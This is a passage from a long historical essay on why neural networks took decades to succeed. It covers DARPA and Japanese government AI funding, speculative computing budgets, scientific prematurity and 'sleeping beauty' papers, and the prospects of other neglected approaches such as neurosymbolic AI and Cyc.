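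The AI part of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative relied mainly on expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists. According to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book on gwern's website, existing systems held about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them per second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules and 12,000 per second. Computers became fast enough, but nobody found a practical way to write and manage so many rules. MYCIN, an early expert system, had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. At that pace, 30,000 would take more than 1,200 person-years.

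Neural networks got little of the US government's AI funding in the late 1980s. Bernard Widrow, whose group had given up on them in the 1960s, wrote in 1988 that DARPA and other agencies had begun to fund the field "at low levels" (*DARPA Neural Network Study*, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 1989). Jack Schwartz, who ran DARPA's main computing office from 1987 to 1989, started a programme in neural modelling. But he cut the office's total budget for AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, so the new programme's share can't have been large.

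Schwartz thought AI lacked basic ideas and that money could not supply them. "If you don't have the idea," he said, "you can't create it by a crash program." He preferred to back technologies that were already improving quickly, which in the late 1980s he thought meant parallel computing. He was right about expert systems. By the same reasoning, a sponsor should have spent only modestly on neural networks until computers got faster.

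Strategic Computing still helped neural networks indirectly. It supported Carnegie Mellon's Warp and the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 simple processors. By November 1987, researchers had run backpropagation on both. It helped pay for the Navlab, the van that ALVINN later steered. It also supported MOSIS, a service that made prototype chips for universities, typically within two months and for a few hundred dollars. One of those chips was James Clark's Geometry Engine, which *ARPA and SCI* counts as early work on GPUs.

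### The DARPA Neural Network Study

Widrow was writing as director of a study that DARPA's Tactical Technology Office had commissioned from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The study's panels worked from October 1987 to February 1988 and heard roughly 250 presentations, including one by Minsky. The physicist Richard Feynman raised three questions that came up throughout: what good are neural networks, how do you know, and how well do other techniques do the same things?

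Presenters described 77 applications, but only four had led to systems in use. One was a single-neuron device that steadied the signal on long-distance telephone lines.

The study measured a network's size in connections and a computer's speed in connections processed per second. A million connections per second is two million FLOP/s. The table gives some of Lincoln Laboratory's figures, with the time each machine would have needed for AlexNet's training arithmetic.

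| Machine | Connections it could store | Connections per second | AlexNet's training arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM PC/AT | 100,000 | 25,000 | 300,000 years |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | 64 million | 13 million | 570 years |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 2 million | 50 million | 150 years |
| MX-1, an experimental machine | 50 million | 120 million | 62 years |
| Forecast for about 1994 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 2.7 days |

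The Connection Machine's figure of 13 million connections per second is surprisingly low. It equals about 26 million FLOP/s, yet Roland and Shiman report that by 1988 the CM-2 sustained 2 to 10 billion FLOP/s on large problems. The early neural network programs evidently ran at about one percent of that speed or less. Lincoln Laboratory complained that programming these parallel computers for neural networks was very complex. A bigger hardware budget would therefore have bought much less than its size suggested until somebody wrote better software.

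The forecast was far too optimistic. It implied that within five or six years, special chips and optical devices would process connections about twice as fast as the two GPUs that trained AlexNet in 2012. The fastest general-purpose computer of November 1993 was about sixteen times slower than that. Some of the people assessing the hardware also had a stake in it. The panel on simulation tools included members from HNC, TRW and SAIC, which were all developing machines or circuit boards for neural networks.

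### Four hundred million dollars, or thirty-three

The study led to a proposal to spend $400 million over eight years, according to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*. *Military Funding*, a Swarthmore College web page, gives the figure as $390 million. In November 1988 DARPA said it would spend only $33 million over 17 months and then decide from the results whether to continue, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. That is about $23 million a year, a little under half the proposed rate. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* described the programme as a two-year "seed grant" to explore what advantages neural networks had over conventional computing.

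DARPA did continue its programme, which ran for eight years in total, according to Alspector and Dietterich (2020) in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*. They also say neural networks were clearly superior in tests on speech, sonar and the automatic recognition of military targets, but they give no figures, and their article acknowledges DARPA's support.

Published comparisons from the period are less favourable to neural networks. *Practical Characteristics of Neural Network and Conventional Pattern Classifiers* (Lee and Lippmann, 1989) tested eight methods on two speech tasks and two artificial ones. Error rates were statistically equivalent on almost all the tasks, though the methods differed by orders of magnitude in other respects. In a follow-up with two neural networks and five conventional methods, Lippmann and a colleague again found that error rates could be equivalent.

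Richard Lippmann worked at Lincoln Laboratory and edited the DARPA study's chapters on theory, so he was hardly an opponent. The study describes a network of his that learned to tell ten spoken vowels apart. It used about 330 examples from 67 speakers, half for training and half for testing, and made as many errors as the best conventional method. The study also describes a network built by Terrence Sejnowski that used sonar echoes to distinguish a metal cylinder from a rock on the sea floor. It classified 90 percent of 104 test echoes correctly, which compared favourably with human operators and conventional software.

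These tests compared small networks with rival methods on small datasets, so they could not show what would happen with a thousand times as much data and computing power. An official who read the results carefully would have had good reason to keep funding the research, but little reason to buy a supercomputer for it.

### Chips that ordinary computers overtook

DARPA put part of its neural network effort into special hardware. Intel made an analog chip called ETANN, which represented numbers with continuously varying electrical signals, and a digital one called the Ni1000. Adaptive Solutions made a digital chip called CNAPS. The company's founder, Dan Hammerstrom, writing in Alspector and Dietterich's article, credits DARPA with a key role in investing in and guiding this work.

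A chip that does only a neural network's arithmetic can be faster and cheaper than an ordinary processor, but ordinary processors improved so quickly that designers had little time to profit from this. By Schmidhuber's rule, a chip with a tenfold advantage loses it in five years, and designing the chip and writing its software take up part of that time. Hammerstrom asks why anyone would design a new architecture when moving to the next manufacturing process doubled the performance for the price.

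A chip with a larger advantage could have stayed ahead for longer. By the same rule, Bell Labs' ANNA chip had a 500-fold lead that should have taken more than 13 years to disappear. ANNA didn't train networks, though, and a chip with the same advantage in training would have mattered much more.

GPUs avoided this problem because gamers kept paying for new generations. A government could have paid for new generations of neural network chips in the same way, but it would have had to keep doing so for many years without a large market.

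### Japan changes its bet

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the Fifth Generation project from 1982 to 1992, at a cost usually estimated at about $400 million. Its planners wanted machines that could reason with human knowledge and translate between languages. They based the project on logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer runs it by searching for a proof. They expected logic programs to suit parallel computers because different branches of the search can often run at the same time.

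The project produced working parallel computers and software for them, but found few customers. *ARPA and SCI* says most Western assessments describe it as a failure, or at least a poor return on the money. Roland and Shiman, however, credit it with strengthening computer technology in Japan, although they think the American lead in AI and software grew over the same period. Like DARPA, the ministry had chosen an approach that looked promising in the early 1980s and found that faster hardware couldn't make up for the approach's weaknesses.

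The ministry's next large programme, Real World Computing, ran from 1992 to 2001 and funded neural networks alongside parallel and optical computers. Its budget was again in the hundreds of millions of dollars. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on funding, since the same ministry spent on a similar scale but backed different methods.

The programme produced nothing like AlexNet. It is probably best known for SCore, software for making clusters of PCs work together. Cost alone can't explain this. By 2000, hardware that could do AlexNet's arithmetic in a month cost about $168,000, which such a programme could have paid many times over. Japan also had Fukushima and Amari, two of the field's most inventive researchers.

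As an experiment, the ministry's programme has serious flaws. The ministry divided its money among many groups and several kinds of computing, computing power was still expensive for most of the programme's life, and nobody had a million labelled photographs. The programme is therefore weak evidence against the idea that a focused effort could have succeeded, but fairly good evidence that adding neural networks to a large research budget was not enough.

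### What $400 million could have bought

Suppose that in 1990 a government had set aside $400 million for neural networks alone, about the cost of the Fifth Generation project or of the proposal to DARPA, and had spent $200 million on a computer and the rest on people and data. If the early-1990s supercomputer price of $1 million per GFLOP/s applied in 1993, Schmidhuber's rule gives a price of about $4 million per GFLOP/s in 1990 and $250,000 in 1996.

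| Year of purchase | Speed for $200 million | One AlexNet run | A hundred AlexNet runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | 50 GFLOP/s | 109 days | 30 years |
| 1993 | 200 GFLOP/s | 27 days | 7½ years |
| 1996 | 800 GFLOP/s | 7 days | 2 years |

A government that waited until 1996 to buy its computer could have finished a hundred full-sized runs by 1998, 14 years before AlexNet. The photographs would have cost about $2.6 million in 1995, a minor expense. Researchers could have spent the years before 1996 collecting them and testing ideas on smaller networks.

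The table is accurate only if the computer runs at full speed all the time and programmers can divide the work among its processors. At a quarter of full speed, the hundred runs would last until about 2004. A hundred is also a guess at how many runs would be enough. Even so, the calculation suggests that money could have shortened the delay. In 1996 a determined government could have afforded both the dataset and many failed runs.

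Speech looks even more promising. If the Berkeley group's trend had held, halving the error rate would have taken the 1996 machine about ten weeks of computation. If transcription cost $200 per hour of speech, which is another guess, the 14,000 hours of data would have cost $2.8 million. The biggest uncertainty is the trend, which rests on only two doublings.

Even this budget would not have made language models like GPT practical. Training the first GPT once would have taken the 1996 machine more than three years, and training GPT-2 would have taken about 40.

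### Why no government did this

The imaginary government knows that a network of 60 million weights, trained on a million photographs, is worth aiming for, but no real sponsor knew this in 1990 or even in 1996. Lippmann's comparisons showed no general advantage for neural networks, support vector machines read digits about as well, and the Berkeley speech results had not yet appeared.

Sponsors also had to defend their choices. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director when Strategic Computing began, insisted on specific applications because he believed Congress and the armed forces would not pay for a general improvement in technology. Later directors wanted proof of progress. When the neural network programme began, a decision on its future was due after 17 months. The Berkeley group's largest speech network would have needed longer than that on a typical research workstation.

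Expert systems suited this kind of funding because they could give useful results early. One of Strategic Computing's systems, DART, helped plan military transport during the Gulf War. *ARPA and SCI* cites a claim by DARPA's director, Victor Reis, that DART repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI within months. That seems generous, but no neural network of the time was comparably useful to the military.

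According to Communications of the ACM, AI grants of every kind became harder to get after the boom, and attendance at AI conferences fell from 1986 until about 1999. Researchers would therefore have found it unusually hard to get a government to buy a large computer in the years when one would have been most useful for neural networks.

A sponsor could have helped without knowing which method would win. DARPA's speech competition in the 1970s did not prescribe a method, and a statistical one won. Alspector and Dietterich recount that the competition required only a system, built within five years, that understood connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and less than 10 percent semantic errors.

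A similar contest for photographs in the late 1990s would have cost a few million dollars, far less than the supercomputer. A neural network might not have won at first, since support vector machines won the first two ImageNet contests. But researchers would have had the photographs when computing became affordable in about 2003, instead of waiting until 2009. This is probably the most realistic way government money could have shortened the delay, and it would have saved a few years at most.

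## Are long-delayed discoveries common in science?

Gregor Mendel presented his experiments on heredity in peas in 1865, and biologists made almost no use of them for 35 years. If such long delays are common in science, the delay to neural networks needs no special explanation. But some discoveries are delayed because nobody pays attention to them, and others because nobody can do much with them yet, and more attention would have helped only the first kind.

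### Premature discoveries

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent called a discovery premature, or ahead of its time, if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge.

His main example was Oswald Avery's discovery in 1944 that genes are made of DNA. Avery's group had turned harmless bacteria into dangerous ones with an extract from a dangerous strain, and found that the active substance was DNA. But most chemists thought DNA repeated the same four units in the same order, so it didn't seem able to carry information. At a 1950 symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave Avery's result more than a passing mention. Chemists then learned that the proportions of the four units differ between species. When a new experiment in 1952 also indicated that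 genes are made of DNA, geneticists accepted the idea within months.

Stent didn't mean that geneticists had never heard of Avery's work. They knew about it but couldn't build on it.

Another of his examples is a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, which the chemist Michael Polanyi published between 1914 and 1916. Polanyi had good experimental evidence, but his theory conflicted with what physicists had just learned about electrical forces in matter. A better theory of those forces removed the conflict in the 1930s, but by then Polanyi's idea had such a bad reputation that nobody rediscovered it until the 1950s. His theory was therefore premature for about twenty years and then neglected for roughly another twenty.

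Backpropagation was not premature in Stent's sense, because it applies the chain rule, which mathematicians already knew. The idea that a network could learn well with far more weights than examples comes closer to being premature, since it contradicted the rule of ten examples per weight. dynomight's sentence about 10²¹ FLOP fits Stent's definition best, because nobody in 2000 could have got from accepted knowledge to a useful language model of that size in a few simple steps.

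### Objections to Stent

Ernest Hook, a public-health professor at Berkeley, collected replies to Stent from scientists, historians and philosophers in *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (2002). Stephen Brush praised the book but noted that its contributors did not reach agreement.

An obvious difficulty is deciding whose accepted knowledge counts. Elihu Gerson calls premature discovery a "failure of intersection among social worlds" in the title of his chapter, which places the problem between groups of people instead of between ideas. Avery's case supports him. Hook, who defends Stent's concept, recounts in *Scientific Dissent* that other microbiologists quickly repeated Avery's experiment on other bacteria. Protein chemists suspected that traces of protein had contaminated the DNA. Most geneticists worked on larger organisms and didn't know enough biochemistry to judge who was right.

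Stent's definition also fits false claims. He applied it to extrasensory perception and to reports that an animal could acquire a memory by being injected with another animal's tissue, and he thought scientists were right not to spend time on either. Polanyi said that the rejection of his own theory was unavoidable, because a field has to presume that evidence against its accepted view is wrong. This is a fair defence of the people who doubted neural networks, but it doesn't help a sponsor tell a premature discovery from a mistake.

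Some of the standard examples are doubtful too. The geneticist Barbara McClintock's colleagues supposedly rejected her work on maize, but according to a review in American Scientist, her biographer Nathaniel Comfort found that other scientists took her seriously and that her 1951 presentation aroused interest. Mir and Ausloos (2025) recount in *Forsaking your own* that Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, argued in 1970 that the story of Mendel's neglect was exaggerated.

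### Sleeping beauties

Citation records allow a broader test than famous anecdotes. Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, used the name "sleeping beauty" for a paper that other researchers hardly cite for years and then suddenly cite a lot. He measured three things:

- how deeply the paper sleeps, where deep sleep means at most one citation a year on average
- how long the sleep lasts, from five to ten years in his study
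- how many citations the paper gets in the four years after it wakes, with a minimum of 21

His most extreme case was a 1986 paper on supergravity, a theory in physics. Nobody cited it for ten years, and then it got 64 citations over the next four. The physicist who first cited it had rediscovered the phenomenon himself, and a colleague remembered the old paper.

Other researchers used different rules. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, followed papers for 20 years. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) looked at physics papers that had no citations in their first five years.

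| Study | Papers | Required late success | Number found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glänzel and Garfield | 450,000 published in 1980 | After five years of few citations, at least 50 in the next 15 years, or ten times a benchmark for the journal | 60 |
| Van Raan | About 1 million published in 1988 | After ten years of deep sleep, at least 21 citations in four years | 48 |
| *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* | 989,205 uncited physics papers | At least five citations a year in the next two years | 52 |

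Long-delayed success is very rare by these rules, though more cases qualify under looser ones. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance that a paper with few or no early citations becomes a sleeping beauty at about one in a thousand.

Whether a paper counts as a case of delayed recognition can depend on the rule used. Mir and Ausloos checked the 1980 article in which Garfield introduced the term "delayed recognition". Other researchers cited it only ten times in 25 years, so it was in "deep sleep" by van Raan's definition. But it fails Garfield's own test, which allows at most ten citations in the first decade, including self-citations. It had 21 by 1990, 16 of them from Garfield himself.

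### The beauty coefficient

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided fixed limits by giving every paper a score, which they called the beauty coefficient. It compares the paper's citations each year with a straight line drawn from its first year to its best year. If *c*ₜ is the number of citations at age *t*, and the peak comes at age *m*, the height of the line is

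*ℓ*ₜ = *c*₀ + (*c*ₘ − *c*₀) × *t*/*m*

and the score is

*B* = Σ (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ), added up from *t* = 0 to *t* = *m*.

Dividing by the citations makes early attention count against a paper. The 1 in the formula prevents division by zero in years without any citations. Here is an invented paper that gets 24 citations over five years:

| Age in years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
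| Citations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Line minus citations | 0 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Contribution to *B* | 0 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Its score is 18. A paper whose citations rise steadily along the line scores zero, and one whose citations rise quickly at first can score below zero.

Ke and colleagues calculated the score for 22,379,244 papers from the natural and social sciences that had at least one citation. The scores run smoothly from low to very high, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. They concluded that sleeping beauties are far from exceptional.

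This conflicts less with the earlier studies than it seems to. A score of 33.21 was enough for the top one percent, and a paper that goes uncited for ten years and then peaks at eight citations in a year scores 36. Modest late success is therefore fairly common, but it is still rare for a paper to become important after a long delay. The thousandth-highest score was about 318, and the highest was 11,600, for a 1906 paper on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces.

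Chance doesn't explain the high scores. Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, without letting any paper cite a later one. No paper scored above 30 in the reshuffled data, whereas one paper from 1951 scored 1,722 in the real data.

A late burst of citations doesn't prove that people had neglected the idea. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few numbers, is sixth on the list. This method dates the start of its burst to 2002, but statisticians had already used the technique for decades without citing Pearson much. Thirteen of the top fifteen papers had bursts that began between 1994 and 2007, which suggests a common cause, perhaps online archives, the growth in publishing or the rise of nanotechnology (several of the papers are about surfaces and tiny particles).

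Most of the late attention to the thousand highest-scoring papers came from outside their original fields. In about 80 percent of these papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines.

### Ignored or unusable?

*Long Short-Term Memory* (1997) was the tenth most cited paper of 2023, according to Nature. Its method was not hidden before it became popular. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also presented it at the field's main conference, in *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* (1996). But the evidence they could offer at the time was limited. The 1997 abstract reports experiments with artificial data, on which the LSTM learned much faster than competing methods. People who wanted to recognise speech or translate text had little reason to switch until computers could train it on real recordings and documents.

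Fukushima also waited decades for a major prize. He published his convolutional network, the neocognitron, in 1980 and received one for it only in 2021, as the Franklin Institute's *Kunihiko Fukushima* records. But Bell Labs was using the basic design by 1989, long before it brought him much fame, so the dates of prizes and citations exaggerate how long people ignored it.

Other ideas did suffer real neglect. The table uses Schmidhuber's date for backpropagation and gwern's for residual connections.

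| Idea | In print | What happened next | Why it waited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backpropagation | 1970 | Nobody applied it to neural networks for twelve years | Mostly neglect |
| Neocognitron | 1980 | Bell Labs combined its design with backpropagation by 1989 | Needed better training and faster computers |
| Residual connections | 1988 | The field forgot them until 2015 | Networks were too small, and later neglect |
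| LSTM | 1997 | It won handwriting competitions in 2009 | Needed computing power and data |

One way to separate the two causes is to look at how long an idea stayed unused after it became practical. Residual connections may have stayed unused for about five years, because by 2010 a graphics card could train networks with several hidden layers. Like Polanyi's theory, they failed at first for a good reason and stayed forgotten after that reason no longer applied.

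Schmidhuber gives both explanations for his own work. In *Deep Learning* (2019), he recalls that few people were interested in the ideas his group published in 1990 and 1991. He told *Nature* that some old AI papers lack recognition partly because they proposed ideas that were not yet feasible. The second explanation is more telling because he often complains about missing credit.

### When several people make the same discovery

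In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that an invention becomes close to inevitable once the knowledge it depends on exists. The sociologist Robert Merton later claimed that scientific discoveries are normally made more than once, independently, and that many discoveries credited to one person look unique only because rivals stopped work when they heard about them.

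Frequent independent rediscovery suggests that discoveries are rarely delayed for long after they become possible. Suppose that once a discovery is possible, someone makes it once a year on average, and news of it takes two years to reach everyone. The chance that someone else repeats it before hearing about it is then 86 percent. If people make it only once every 20 years on average, the chance is about 10 percent.

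The list can't show how many discoveries people could have made but didn't. Stent also objected that repeated discoveries are rarely identical. He thought that without James Watson and Francis Crick, other people would have worked out the structure of DNA in pieces over many months or years. But that would have been a short delay, so his objection gives little support to the idea that discoveries can be delayed by decades.

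Avery's discovery seems to have depended more on one person. According to *A Speculative History of DNA*, only two other people were working on the same change in bacteria in the 1930s. Neither tried to identify the substance that caused it, and both died in the Second World War. Even so, the 1952 experiment pointed to DNA by a different method eight years after Avery.

Backpropagation is a good example of repeated invention. In the early and middle 1980s, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams and at least two others independently found it as a way to train neural networks. This suggests that some prerequisite had recently arrived, probably computers fast enough to make the experiments worthwhile (gwern would add that researchers could now tolerate more failed runs). But the mathematics was ready much earlier, as shown by the versions that people working on other problems produced in 1963 and 1970.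 News also travelled slowly between fields. If it took 15 years to arrive, even a discovery that people make once in 20 years would have a 53 percent chance of being repeated in the meantime. So the repeated invention of backpropagation is weaker evidence of inevitability than it seems.

### Discoveries that could have come earlier

In *Postmature scientific discovery?*, Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986) call a discovery postmature, as opposed to premature, if scientists could have made it earlier with the methods they had, would have understood it, and could have appreciated why it mattered.

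In "Postmature Scientific Discovery?" (1986), Harriet Zuckerman and Joshua Lederberg discuss Lederberg's own discovery, with Edward Tatum, that bacteria can exchange genes in a form of sex. They judge that the experiment was possible in principle by 1908, but nobody succeeded until 1946. Bacteriologists believed that bacteria only divide, and regarded reports of variation as signs of a contaminated sample. They mostly studied disease, while geneticists preferred larger organisms, so neither field took up the question. Lederberg was a medical student and could risk failure. He arrived in Tatum's laboratory in March 1946 and had his result by early May. He was also lucky, because the methods of 1946 would have revealed gene exchange in only about 5 percent of strains.

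Backpropagation in small networks would have passed all three tests in about 1970. Widrow's group had looked for such a method for years and would have understood and wanted it. The symmetry network needed nine million FLOP, which would have taken 15 minutes at the 10,000 FLOP/s that university computers had reached by then. A delay of a decade or more was therefore avoidable, though for a method that solved toy problems.

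AlexNet passes the test of technical possibility only from about 2006, once both computing and labelled photographs were affordable. It is less clear whether it passes the other two tests. Vision researchers would have understood a large convolutional network in 2006, but many would not have appreciated it until they saw it win a competition.

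## Does the comeback show that other neglected approaches will pay off?

The vision researchers who doubted neural networks in 2006 were wrong, and advocates of other unpopular approaches like to cite their mistake. These advocates argue that because experts dismissed neural networks for decades, an approach that experts dismiss today may be the next to succeed. The premise is roughly true. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) says that mainstream machine-learning researchers didn't take neural networks seriously for nearly 30 years.

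### Who makes the argument

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for thirty years for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he accuses leading machine-learning researchers of trying to "keep a good idea, neurosymbolic AI, down". He says Hinton, once an outsider himself, now dismisses the approach. In 2018 Hinton compared such hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Marcus thinks this attitude probably caused years of delay for tools like Code Interpreter, which lets a language model write and run Python programs.

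Besides citing the dismissal, Marcus points out that language models score higher on several tests when they can run programs, which is the right kind of evidence. But his claim of victory depends on a broad definition. The researcher François Chollet, whom he quotes, counts any language model with a code interpreter as neurosymbolic. By that definition the approach has succeeded, though mostly as a tool that a large neural network operates. It is also hardly neglected any more, since Scientific American calls neurosymbolic AI "the hottest buzzword in town".

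Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, concede that people disagree about whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a dedicated logic solver. They also admit that their field has no unified framework, but add that "this was perhaps true too during the early days of deep learning". Early deep learning did lack one, but so do most young research programmes, including those that fail.

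Advocates of neuromorphic computing draw a closer parallel with deep learning. They build chips that imitate the brain, with artificial neurons that send each other brief pulses. In *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025) write that their field and deep learning "both endured long periods of limited success", and that neuromorphic systems now "stand on the cusp of their own 'AlexNet moment'". Because AlexNet used just two GPUs, they think a small neuromorphic machine might be enough for a breakthrough.

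Those two GPUs were cheap and fast because gamers had paid for many earlier generations, and neuromorphic chips have no such market yet. Kudithipudi and colleagues chart the field's progress by the number of neurons in each system, from about 500 in Rosenblatt's perceptron to 5.2 billion in a recent machine. The chart includes ETANN, one of the neural network chips that ordinary processors overtook in the 1990s. The neuron count doesn't show whether these machines are catching up with GPUs at anything. The researchers themselves warn against judging the field's maturity by a single measure.

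### The approaches that didn't come back

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing lessons from successes without counting similar cases that failed. People tell the story of neural networks because the approach came back. To find out how often neglected approaches come back, we need to look at others that began with similar hopes, including those that failed.

| Approach | Promise | Period | Present standing |
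| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyc | A program that learns by reading, once people have typed in enough common sense | Since 1984 | Some business and government users, no breakthrough |
| Lisp machines | Computers built for symbolic AI's main programming language | Late 1970s to early 1990s | Gone |
| Genetic programming | Programs that evolve instead of being written | Since about 1990 | A niche method, with some revival |
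| Boltzmann machines | A simple learning rule that the brain might use | Since 1983 | Little used since about 2011 |
| Capsule networks | Image recognition that understands how parts make up an object | Since 2017 | Little used |

Cyc is the best test of whether persistence and money are enough. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to record common sense by hand as logical statements, and predicted that it would eventually learn from ordinary text and run its own scientific experiments. In 1986 he estimated that it would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) reports that the project has used about 2,000 person-years and $200 million and contains some 30 million statements. Cyc therefore received as much labour as Lenat had estimated and at least sixty times as many rules, but it still didn't achieve the breakthrough he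 had predicted.

Cyc had some uses. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* reports that the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic turned to it for help, and Belle and Marcus think some of its ideas could make language models more trustworthy. But Liu finds no evidence that it has general intelligence, and complains that its company's secrecy made matters worse.

Lisp machines failed for a different reason. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and their market collapsed in the late 1980s, when ordinary workstations could run the same programs for much less. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the cheap computers that replaced expert systems later benefited neural networks.

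Genetic programming starts with random programs, tests them on a task, and combines parts of the best ones to make the next generation. John Koza, its best-known advocate, reported that it had reinvented several patented electronic circuits. In 1999 he had a cluster of 1,000 Pentium computers, about five times as many processors as Bunyip, and said the results became more impressive as his computing power grew. Genetic programming still didn't become the dominant approach. In 2025 Google DeepMind revived the idea in AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes the changes to each program, so it may yet succeed in some form.

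Boltzmann machines and capsule networks are both connectionist approaches. In a Boltzmann machine's "wake" phase, the network looks at data and strengthens the connection between any two units that are on together. In its "sleep" phase, it generates its own patterns and weakens the connections between units that are on together in those patterns. In his slides *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) calls this "amazingly simple", and it needs no backward pass. But the network has to settle before each measurement of which units are on together, and this takes far too long. The simplified version that researchers used for pretraining also helped Netflix predict which films its users would like. Hinton told Galanos (2024) that Boltzmann machines were "a great idea that never worked that well".

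Capsule networks, another of Hinton's ideas, replace each unit's single number with a list of numbers, so that a unit can describe a part of an object as well as detect it. *The Hardware Lottery* used them as an example of an idea that runs badly on today's chips. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues challenge the assumption that these networks break objects down into parts. They blame the design, so better chips won't help if they are right.

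Somebody who correctly predicted in 1985 that neural networks would come back could still have spent twenty years on the wrong kind of network. Even the most successful dissenters have mixed records. Hinton backed backpropagation, but also Boltzmann machines and capsules. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that he is content to be out of step with his field, perhaps for decades, because "occasionally I have been proved right in the past".

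We can't calculate a success rate from these five cases, because they are all famous and the list omits approaches that vanished without attracting any money. That omission makes the odds look better than they are. Two of the five, Cyc and Lisp machines, also started out in favour. But some of the failures may not be final, since a list of failures drawn up in 1995 might well have included neural networks. IEEE Spectrum reports that by the 1990s neither symbolic AI nor neural networks were academically fashionable, "because both strategies seemed to have flopped", so an observer then could not have picked the winner by asking which one the experts had given up on.

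### A hundred neglected approaches

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5 of 100 neglected approaches will eventually succeed. Experts have dismissed all 100, so knowing that they dismissed a particular one doesn't change its 5 percent chance of success.

Suppose that 80 percent of the approaches that will succeed and 10 percent of those that will fail improve steadily when researchers give them more computing power.

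| Group | Will succeed | Will fail | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All dismissed approaches | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Those that improve steadily | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Those that don't | 1 | 85.5 | 1% |

Steady improvement raises an approach's chance of success sixfold, because it is eight times as common among successes as among failures. The approach is still more likely to fail than succeed. If 40 percent of failures also showed steady improvement, the chance of success would be less than 10 percent. Genetic programming is a reason for caution, because by Koza's account it also improved steadily.

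The example assumes that experts dismiss good and bad approaches equally often. If experts have any skill at judging approaches, a dismissal should count slightly against an idea. Suppose the 100 approaches are new, and experts later dismiss 90 percent of the future failures but only half of the future successes. A dismissed approach then has about a 3 percent chance of succeeding.

In *Neglect*, Hodgeson (2023) uses the same kind of reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. He was writing for AE Studio, a software company that also researches AI alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. He imagines a plan with 1,000 steps, each with a 0.5 percent chance of being flawed, and a critic who misjudges 2 percent of steps. About 5 steps are flawed and 995 are sound. The critic will object to 4.9 of the flawed steps and 19.9 of the sound ones, so about 80 percent of the objections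 are mistaken. He concludes that people are usually wrong to discard an idea because of a weak step.

The arithmetic is right, but it works only because nearly all the steps are sound to begin with. A plan succeeds only if every step holds, and his own figures put the chance of that at 0.66 percent. A critic who rejected every such plan without reading it would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

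Hodgeson has a better argument, which is that even a 0.66 percent chance may be worth pursuing when the stakes are high enough. AE Studio is still hiring people to work on "promising, but neglected, alignment problems".

Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI, took a similar view of neural networks. Hinton told Galanos that Newell didn't believe in them at all, but thought it was good for Carnegie Mellon to have one person working on them in case they eventually succeeded. To continue with invented numbers, suppose success would be worth $100 million. A 5 percent chance of success would justify spending $1 million on a researcher, but not $20 million on a laboratory. A 30 percent chance would justify either. The comeback of neural networks is a reasonable argument for hiring the researcher, but a sponsor needs more than that to justify funding the laboratory.

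### What each explanation predicts

The signs worth watching depend on what held neural networks back.

If a lack of computing power held neural networks back, a forecaster judging other neglected approaches should watch the price of a trial run. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report that led Britain to cut its funding for AI. Hinton, who was a student at the time, now basically agrees with it. He told Galanos that Lighthill and the symbolic researcher John McCarthy both seem to have assumed that computers wouldn't get a million times faster, and that Lighthill was right if you accept that assumption. By Schmidhuber's rule of thumb, the same money bought a million times as much computing in 2003 as in 1973.

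Performance curves are more useful because they can suggest when a neglected method might catch up. Suppose the favoured method gets 20 percent of test questions wrong, and each tenfold increase in computing removes a tenth of its errors. A neglected rival gets 30 percent wrong, but each tenfold increase removes a quarter of its errors. The rival catches up after a 170-fold increase, which takes about 11 years if computing gets ten times cheaper every five years. If each tenfold increase removes only a fifth of the rival's errors, catching up takes about 17 years. Small mistakes in measuring the curves therefore shift the date a lot, and the forecast assumes that both trends continue.

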